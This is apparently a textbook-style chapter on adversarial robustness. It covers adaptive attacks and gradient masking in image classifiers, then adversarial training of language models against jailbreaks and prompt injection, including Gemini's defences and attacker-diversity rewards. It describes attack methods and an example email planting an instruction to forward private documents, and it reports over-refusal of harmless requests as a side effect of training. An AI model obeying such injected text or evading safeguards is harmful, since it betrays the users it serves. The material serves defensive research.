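An adaptive attack is designed or retrained against a particular defence. Without such an attack, a high score may only mean that the defence stops the attacks its developers tried. For instance, the image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM withstood FGSM but not PGD. The problem also arises outside image classification. A Go program that has learned to beat a hostile opponent may lose again once that opponent retrains, and a language model may refuse a known malicious prompt but follow a reworded one.

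*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that the attacker also has the advantage of needing only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

### Testing against an informed attacker

Athalye and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker. If the defence made random choices, the attacker knew how it made them but not how they would turn out. The attacker also had to stay within the perturbation limit that the defence's developers had chosen, because breaking a network with larger changes is often easy and doesn't refute a claim about smaller ones.

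The attack has to target the whole system. Suppose a detector screens images before they reach a classifier. An attack on the classifier alone may produce images that the detector rejects, which makes the system look safe. An informed attacker searches for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. NIST's taxonomy (2025) reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that later work found that detection is as hard as building a robust classifier.

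Testers should then give the attack more steps and more random starts until its success rate levels off. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on how many each attack needed to converge. An attack with too few steps can make a network look much more robust than it is, as three-step PGD did with the collapsed network that Pan studied.

Raising the perturbation limit is a separate check on the attack itself. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can get more than 10% of CIFAR-10 right in that case, because it has to give every image the same label and each of the ten labels is correct for a tenth of them. If an attack at this limit still leaves a classifier with 30% accuracy, the attack isn't working properly, and its results at smaller limits are suspect too.

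### Gradient masking

Gradient masking hides damaging inputs from attacks without removing them. It can arise during training, as in catastrophic overfitting, or a designer can build it in, often unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues call the built-in kind obfuscated gradients. They found three causes and a way to bypass each.

Some defences shatter the gradient, which means they make it missing or wrong. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 before the network sees it. This erases many small changes, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves. But an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 can still lower a pixel from 0.52 to 0.49, and its rounded value then drops from 0.67 to 0.33, so the defence enlarges the change more than tenfold.

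To find such changes, the attacker runs the image through the complete system but computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. Writing $g$ for the rounding and $f$ for the network, the approximation at an image $\hat{x}$ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, replaces any component that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation, but only on the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

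Randomised defences cause a different difficulty. If the system resizes the image at random, each run gives a different gradient, and a single one is a poor guide. The attacker can average over many random transformations $t$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Averaging 100 independent runs cuts the random error to about a tenth of a single run's, so the attack targets the defence's typical behaviour rather than one random draw.

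The third cause is a long loop, which some defences use to adjust the image repeatedly, for example to bring it closer to something an image generator could have produced. The backward pass through the loop multiplies many factors together. Fifty factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient to about $10^{-15}$ of its size, and fifty factors of 1.5 enlarge it more than 600 million times. The attacker can avoid the loop $g$ by searching only among images that $g$ leaves unchanged. If a function $h$ produces only such images, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, the attacker changes $z$ and takes the gradient through $h$, which is easy to differentiate.

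Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds damaging inputs where gradient attacks find none.
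- A larger perturbation limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases. They focused on defences that inject random noise into the network, whose apparent robustness often comes from gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete. Any one of the signs is good reason to distrust a result, but a defence that shows none of them still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

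### The studies of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 machine learning conference ICLR, all presented as holding up well against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Dataset and limit | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
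| Detect attacked images from the geometry of the network's internal values | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Switch off internal values at random | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Move the image towards ones that a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Replace the image with the closest one a generator can make | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
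| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |

The ℓ2 limits here are averages per pixel, so they aren't comparable with the 0.5 used elsewhere. Some of the papers combined their method with adversarial training, and the table gives the accuracy of the method alone. The 55% overstates the strength of the generator-based defence. Athalye and colleagues showed that its underlying idea offers no protection, but imperfections in the real generator made their best attack less effective.

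The two defences that didn't rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. Cascade training, the weaker one, uses a many-step attack on one network to make adversarial examples for training a second. The second network's other adversarial examples come from one-step attacks. Cascade training kept 15% accuracy under attack, while PGD training kept 47% at about twice the perturbation limit.

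Developers responded by including adaptive attacks in their own papers. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and broke all of them, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The thirteen were chosen as instructive cases, so the result does not show that every defence of the period was broken, but it does show that surviving a developer's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

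One of the thirteen defences kept only the few largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could alter which values survived, so the gradient changed abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced it with a smoother estimate, based on how the loss changed at many random points close to the image. PGD with that estimate brought the defended network's accuracy close to zero.

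No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and the successful attacks were often simpler than the attacks in the original papers. Some developers had tested their defence by attacking every component at once, with a separate term in the loss for each. Such a loss is hard to optimise, so the search can miss damaging inputs. Tramèr and colleagues usually did better by working out which component stopped the attacks and attacking that component.

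### Why PGD training held up

PGD training changes only a network's weights, so the trained network has usable gradients and no extra component for an attacker to bypass. Gradient attacks succeed against it on many images. This is reassuring because it means the attacks work as intended and the remaining images are harder to break. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks on the list of five signs.

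The network also trains against an adaptive attack from the start, since the inner attack has access to the current weights at every training step. The network can lower its training loss by making the attack miss damaging inputs rather than by becoming robust, as happens in catastrophic overfitting, where the inner attack takes only one step. This is much harder against an attack that takes several steps from a random start, so the loss then usually falls only if the network becomes more robust.

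PGD training and its successors proved somewhat less robust than first reported. On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 1.8 percentage points below its original figure, and TRADES scores 3.5 points below. The PGD tests had missed damaging inputs near a few images in every hundred. Testers found these inputs with a better search, without needing to find a flaw in the defence.

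### AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes skill and time to design, and two testers may produce attacks of different strength. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, in 2020 to provide a common minimum test.

The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps and, when progress stalls, halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. Like ordinary PGD, it is designed to increase the cross-entropy loss.

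That loss can fail against a very confident network. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 2, 1 and 0.5 before turning them into probabilities, and the first label is correct. The loss is 0.46. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same but makes the loss so small that the computer rounds it and its gradient to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow.

AutoAttack's second attack uses the same adjustable steps with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this is

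$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss equals −0.67 both before and after the multiplication. The standard version of AutoAttack uses a variant that targets up to nine wrong labels, one at a time.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the network fail, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, recolours randomly placed squares in the image and keeps each change that brings the network closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot affect it, but it searches less efficiently.

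AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 clean images correctly and two attacks break 300 of them each, with 150 in common. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they break 450 images, which lowers it to 55%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was below the published figure, often by more than ten points.

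AutoAttack is still a fixed attack, so a developer can end up choosing a defence just because it does well against AutoAttack. The standard version also assumes that the network gives the same answer for the same image every time, which is not true of a randomised defence. It cannot handle a separate detector. Where a component blocks the gradient, only Square Attack still works as designed, and it may run out of queries. A low score under AutoAttack is therefore strong evidence against a defence, but a defence that scores well still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

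### Attacks outside the perturbation set

Adversarial training protects against the changes used in training, and the protection weakens quickly beyond them. *Defense That Attacks* reports results for ImageNet networks trained at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. The table gives their accuracy under 20-step PGD attacks at several limits.

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
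| ResNet50 | 60.6% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 20.6% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| NASNetLarge | 63.5% | 50.9% | 38.3% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 72.4% | 54.7% | 36.6% | 22.2% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

The networks lose most of their accuracy by a perturbation limit of 5/255, with no sudden drop at 2/255. The network that does best on clean images does worst of the three at the largest limit, so a ranking at one limit can reverse at another.

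An attacker who switches to a different norm can cause more trouble than one who raises the limit. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 makes a total change of about 96. An ℓ1 limit of 12 allows only an eighth of that, but the attacker can concentrate it on a dozen values and move each across the whole range from 0 to 1. A network trained only on faint changes spread over the picture has had no training on such large changes to a few values. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other measures.

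Rotations and shifts don't fit within any small norm limit. When a picture moves by one pixel, the value of a pixel on the border between black and white areas can change by the full range, but a person still sees the same object. Engstrom and colleagues showed that small rotations and shifts often fool image classifiers. Gradients were an unreliable guide to the worst rotation. But a rotation combined with a shift has only three adjustable numbers, so an attacker can try every combination on a grid. A grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts takes 775 attempts.

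A patch attack changes only a small area of a picture, but the attacker can put anything there. A patch of five by five pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture, yet the ℓ2 length of the change can reach 8.7, seventeen times the usual limit of 0.5. Patches are a more practical threat than faint noise because an attacker can print one and place it beside an object. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a sticker that made a classifier output the label "toaster".

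Recolouring attacks change colours consistently across the whole image. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) applied a single colour-conversion rule to every pixel, such as one that makes all the greens slightly bluer. The changes to each pixel can be large but hard to notice, because areas that had the same colour still match. They also combined recolouring with ordinary changes to individual pixels, and proved that the combination can produce images that neither attack can produce alone.

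People who want to defeat a real system can use all these methods and cruder ones, such as wearing a wig, which changes an image by more than a small norm limit allows. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. US federal prosecutors later said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

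### Training on several perturbation sets at once

A developer who expects several kinds of attack can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compared two ways to do this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. One runs a separate inner attack for each perturbation set and trains on whichever altered input has the highest loss. The other trains on all the altered inputs and averages their losses. With three sets and ten attack steps for each, the inner attacks alone take 60 units of computation per training step, compared with 20 for one set, so training takes nearly three times as much computation.

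Tramèr and Boneh also proved that a trade-off between kinds of robustness is unavoidable for some data. Their example, similar to the one Tsipras and colleagues had used, has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature by moving it from +1 to −1, but using the whole limit on the weak features would shift their average by only 0.0002.

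A typical input with label +1 has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average 0.03. The ℓ1 attacker changes its strong feature to −1. A typical input with label −1 has a strong feature of −1 and weak features that average −0.03. The ℓ∞ attacker raises each of its weak features by 0.06. Both inputs now have a strong feature of −1 and weak features that average 0.03. The classifier can't tell them apart, but their correct labels differ, so it must get one of them wrong.

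The same holds for the rest of the distribution, so a classifier's accuracies under the ℓ1 attack and the ℓ∞ attack add up to at most 100%, and no classifier can exceed 50% against an attacker who may choose between the two attacks. A classifier that relies on the strong feature has 95% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker and 0% against an ℓ1 attacker who reverses the feature whenever it is right. One that relies on the weak features has about 99.9% accuracy against the ℓ1 attacker and almost 0% against the ℓ∞ attacker.

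It is unclear whether natural images behave like this, just as it is unclear whether they show the trade-off with clean accuracy. But in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, no network trained on several kinds of attack was as robust to each kind as a network trained on that kind alone. On handwritten digits, training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy against the three, because of gradient masking. Training on ℓ∞ attacks led the network to erase faint pixel values with a threshold, as the digit network of Mądry and colleagues had done. The threshold also left the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks without a useful gradient, so they produced few examples for the network to learn from.

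Maini, Wong and Kolter replaced the separate attacks with a single one in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. At each step, their attack computes one gradient and derives a candidate move for each norm. If the gradient for three pixels is (3, −1, 0.5), the ℓ∞ move changes all three pixels by the same amount, the ℓ2 move changes them in proportion to the gradient, and the ℓ1 move may change only the first pixel. The attack projects each candidate back into its own perturbation set and starts the next step from the one with the highest loss. It can therefore switch norms between steps, and training concentrates on whichever kind of perturbation currently raises the loss most.

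A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks had about 46% accuracy against an attacker who could choose between an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and an ℓ1 limit of 12. This was better than earlier methods for several norms and much better than training on ℓ∞ attacks alone, which leaves a network open to ℓ1 attacks. But the developer still has to list the threats in advance, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on these three norms to resist a patch or a rotation.

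### Attacks that transfer from robust networks

Adversarial examples made on one network still transfer to others, including large commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on several public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and sent the altered images to systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They wanted the systems to answer confidently about a different picture from the one the user saw, for example by mistaking one person for another. In hundreds of attempts to falsify identities or evade content filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help against these attacks, because the model answers honestly about what it perceives.

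*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, found that such attacks work especially well when prepared on adversarially trained networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa applied free adversarial training to 36 network designs for ImageNet, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. To test transfer, they made adversarial examples on small networks of four designs and tried them on larger networks of eight designs. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. The table gives the attacked networks' average accuracy on 2,000 images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

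| Network used to make the attack | Attacked network: adversarially trained | Attacked network: ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks crafted on ordinary networks did less harm to robust networks than to ordinary ones. Attacks crafted on robust networks did more harm to both kinds, and the most harm to other robust networks. The pattern held for transfer between convolutional networks and transformers as well as within each family.

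Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. They measured which pixels contributed most to a network's answer. On a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network relied heavily on patches of feather and background. A change that fools the robust network has to interfere with the bird's visible shape, which other networks also depend on. A change that exploits one network's response to feather texture may not affect another network. Attacks also transferred well between ordinary networks of closely related design, such as two sizes of DenseNet, which fits this account.

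The comparison allowed changes of up to 16/255, whereas the robust networks had trained on changes of up to 2/255. Under a direct PGD attack at 5/255, these 36 networks kept only 3–13% accuracy, so they had little protection left at 16/255. Some of their errors were also unrelated to the attack, since they classified only 50–72% of clean images correctly. The study therefore doesn't show that robust networks endanger one another within the limit they trained on.

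Awad and colleagues warn that wide use of adversarial training could make everyone more exposed to transferred attacks. Defenders would change little by avoiding adversarial training, because an attacker can train a robust network or download one. They can, however, add attacks made on other robust networks to their tests. A developer who tests only with attacks made on ordinary networks would see something like the 48.1% in the table and miss the 13.2%.

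### Certificates

Bound propagation computes a certificate by following ranges instead of single values through the network. Given a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, the program calculates limits for each value, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the correct label's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed change can alter the answer. The limits are often too wide because the program does not fully track how values depend on one another. If two units both copy a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but simple range arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Certified training therefore lowers the loss at the worst scores that the limits allow, which makes the network easier to verify but usually reduces clean accuracy more than PGD training does. Exact methods avoid these errors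 but become impractical for large networks. NIST adds that verification tools support only some kinds of operation.

Randomised smoothing certifies larger networks by adding random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and returning the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network gives that label to a share $p$ of noisy copies, then no change with an ℓ2 length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.98$, the guaranteed distance is 0.51, just over the usual limit for CIFAR-10, but with $p=0.90$ it is only 0.32. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise. Because $p$ is an estimate, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and a tight estimate can take tens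 of thousands of runs for one image. NIST notes that only some test images receive a certificate. A certificate also covers only the set of changes it was proved for, so an ℓ2 certificate does not guarantee protection against patches or rotations.

### Adversarial training in NIST's taxonomy

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy lists three classes of defence that have proved resilient against evasion attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It says that stronger attacks used during adversarial training produce a more resilient model, but that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data and requires more computation. According to the taxonomy, how to resist evasion without losing accuracy "remains an open problem".

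On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a public draft of the next edition for comment until 18 December. The draft covers attacks throughout an AI system's life and ways to reduce their harm. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and has added a separate index for them. Attackers can target such a system through a web page or an email as easily as through an altered picture, and a limit on pixel values does not restrict attacks through web pages or emails.

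## Adversarial training of language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get around this with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Developers use adversarial training against both, but they have to replace PGD as the inner attack because it doesn't work on text.

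### What changes when the input is text

PGD relies on small steps, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly. If the attacker may add 20 tokens to a prompt and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible additions. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a standard search through such additions takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per attack. Ten PGD steps are enough to attack a CIFAR-10 image.

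No norm captures "same meaning" either. A limit on the number of changed tokens would allow "keep the file" to become "delete the file", which reverses the request. It would also forbid many changes that preserve the right answer, since two requests can mean the same thing without sharing any words. Developers usually define the perturbation set by where the attacker may write and how much.

Attacks on language models are also usually targeted. A model can give many answers to a harmful prompt, most of them harmless, so the attack targets a particular harmful one. Each training example consists of a harmful prompt $x$, a safe answer $y$ such as a refusal, and the harmful target answer $\hat y$.

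### Training on searched text

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for real text to add to each harmful prompt. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, it was the first adversarial training method to make large language models more robust to a range of attacks. They write its loss in three parts:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;-\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

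Here $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $x+\delta$ is the harmful prompt with the added text. The toward term makes the safe answer more likely, and the away term makes the harmful one less likely. The utility term uses an ordinary prompt $x_u$ with a helpful answer $y_u$. Mazeika and colleagues found this term necessary because the other two alone can lead a model to refuse every prompt.

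To save computation, R2D2 updates the attack text it finds by search only every several training steps, so the model trains partly on attacks designed for slightly older weights.

Even with the utility term, the R2D2 model refused many harmless requests. Earlier tests missed this because they used the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer, when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues kept the template on and wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical style as the harmful training prompts. The model often refused these, apparently because it had learned to react to the style. Ordinary training data may therefore need to resemble the harmful prompts in form, so that the model can distinguish them only by content.

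### Perturbing the embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. These numbers can change by small amounts, so gradient attacks work on them. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker add a change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$, with $\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon$ to between 0.05 and 0.1, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. The attack takes ten steps towards the harmful answer:

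$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^t)\big)$$

The first method, CAT, uses these perturbed embeddings in the same three-part loss. One attack takes about 128 times less compute than in R2D2, and the whole training takes 299 times less.

The away term has no lower limit. Raising the probability of the safe answer from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 1.5, but cutting the probability of an already unlikely harmful answer from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers it by 2.3. CAT therefore sets a cut-off for the toward and away terms, beyond which the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Mazeika and colleagues had suggested an away term based on $\log(1-f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta))$, which has a lower limit, but Xhonneux and colleagues couldn't train a model with it that was both robust and useful.

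Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy $f_0$ from before adversarial training:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The number $h$ measures how much more strongly the attacked model prefers the safe answer than the original model did on the clean prompt. With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, or a preference about 7.4 times as strong. Training does not push $h$ past this target, which keeps the model close to the original and limits needless refusals. The frozen copy of the original model always gets the clean prompt, because training became unstable when the copy got the attacked one.

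Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and tested them against three attacks that use real text. Both methods made the models much more robust, with robustness reaching 100% in some cases, and the models refused far fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model. Because text attacks are slow, the researchers tested only 40 harmful prompts, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

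A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, so it isn't obvious why training on perturbed embeddings protects against real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified model with a linear embedding to analyse how this training affects attacks on the original inputs. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result for adversarial text found by search, in which training on additions of one length can protect against additions that are quadratically longer. If this holds for large models, developers can train on short attacks, which take less compute.

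### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the change further inside the network, to the activations, which are the values that one layer passes to the next. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model before the change and $g_\theta$ the part after it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the targeted version of the objective as

$$\min_\theta\max_{\delta}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\hat y\big)$$

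where $L$ is the usual loss for an answer. The attack makes the safe answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and the model trains to do the reverse. In CAT, by comparison, the attack considers only the harmful answer. The paper's version perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, keeps the ℓ2 length of the change below 6, and takes 16 PGD steps per attack. Other versions change a single layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), for example, uses the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B.

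The middle layers of a language model represent more abstract features than single words. One change to the activations there may have the same effect as many different phrasings, so the developer doesn't need to find the text that would trigger a failure. But some changes correspond to no possible text, and training against them may use up capacity on attacks that nobody could carry out.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes two ways to limit side effects. The developer can alternate adversarial steps with ordinary training on harmless conversations, or add a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model. The attack is also limited to the activations at the prompt, not those at the answer.

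### Mixing text and embeddings

Embedding attacks take less compute than text attacks but are less realistic. *MixAT* (2025) reports that models trained on only one kind generalise poorly to other attacks, and that training on both makes them much more robust. It uses a limited number of text attacks, so training takes about as long as with CAT. Mixing attacks changes the training inputs, but the developer still needs safe target answers, as well as ordinary data to prevent needless refusals. The compute required remains the main obstacle to using text attacks, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives it as the reason for working with embeddings.

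### Training against prompt injection

Prompt injection mainly threatens agents, which work with tools such as a browser or an email account. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise new emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward private documents to a stranger. The agent should ignore that instruction and write the summary. Refusing the user's request would also be a failure, because the user has done nothing wrong.

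Researchers measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack. The perturbation set is any text the attacker can write in a certain place, such as the body of one email. The attacker can't change the user's request or the developer's instructions.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks and described the method in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It built the training data in three steps:

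1. It wrote many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private data.
2. It ran automated attacks against the model and kept thousands of hidden instructions that worked.
3. It added a warning to the prompt, ran the model again on the attacked conversations, and kept the answers that ignored the hidden instruction and completed the user's task.

Google then fine-tuned the model to give these answers and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of showing the model the right answer. The model had written the safe answers itself, so they were close to its normal style, and training on them was less likely to make it worse at other tasks.

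The training data included attacks through email but not through calendar entries. Google ran three automated attacks anew against each model, and the table gives their success rates:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
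| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. After training, attacks made of random tokens almost never worked, even in the calendar, but natural language attacks still often did. The table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, since Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Google thought this greater capability might have made natural language attacks harder to stop.

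A fixed set of attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. Google also tried 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, and their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The 94.6% success rate appeared only with attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 itself.

Adversarial training worked better when combined with a reminder not to reveal private information. Placed after the untrusted material, the reminder cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The reminder provided most of the protection in this case, but it can interfere when users want an agent to share private information with people they trust.

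### When the generated attacks become too similar

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks had overcome twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. An obvious response is to train on attacks from a model that learns to attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion weights, and found that the generated attacks were too similar to one another.

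They trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the agent both carried out the hidden instruction and completed the user's task. They then rewrote the successful attacks as examples of safe behaviour and added them to a training set of fixed attack templates.

The retrained agent resisted attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of one family of attacks that it had not trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A new adaptive attack succeeded in 40% of cases. When it was not under attack, the agent completed 49.5% of tasks, down from 61.9% before retraining.

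He and colleagues found that the generated attacks had collapsed onto two templates. The attacker's reward causes this. If one approach works 60% of the time and another 50%, training makes the attacker use the better one more and more, until it hardly tries the other. The agent then learns to recognise that approach but remains vulnerable to the rest.

Even so, average attack success over five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. However, two of these families have the same names as the two templates onto which the attacker had collapsed, so much of the improvement may come from attacks that were no longer really new to the agent.

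### Rewarding new strategies

The remedy of He and colleagues, RETA, gives the attacker a second reward for variety. Counting different wordings wouldn't work, since a paraphrase can use the same strategy. Instead, a language model describes the strategy behind each attack in a sentence or two, and another program turns the description into a list of numbers $x$. RETA then tries to rebuild $x$ from a dictionary of known basic strategies, the columns of a matrix $V$:

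$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\|x-Vz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The entries of $z$ are the weights of the basic strategies, and the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ sets most of them to zero, so that only a few strategies explain each attack. A language model then reads the descriptions of those few and scores from 1 to 5 how well they account for the new attack. With a score of $s$, the attacker's reward for variety is

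$$1-\frac{s-1}{4}$$

A familiar attack with a score of 5 earns no reward, while one with a score of 2 earns a reward of 0.75. Every 50 training steps, RETA adds successful attacks with scores of 1 or 2 to its archive and learns a new dictionary. The attacker then earns a smaller reward for repeating them.

He and colleagues tested whether this variety helped by training new agents on the attacks from successive stages. Without the variety reward, the attacks became more alike, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 20% to 25%. With the reward, the attacks became more varied, and the rate fell from 50% to 20%. This is weak evidence for the reward, since the run with it started from a much worse agent and ended only five percentage points better than the run without it.

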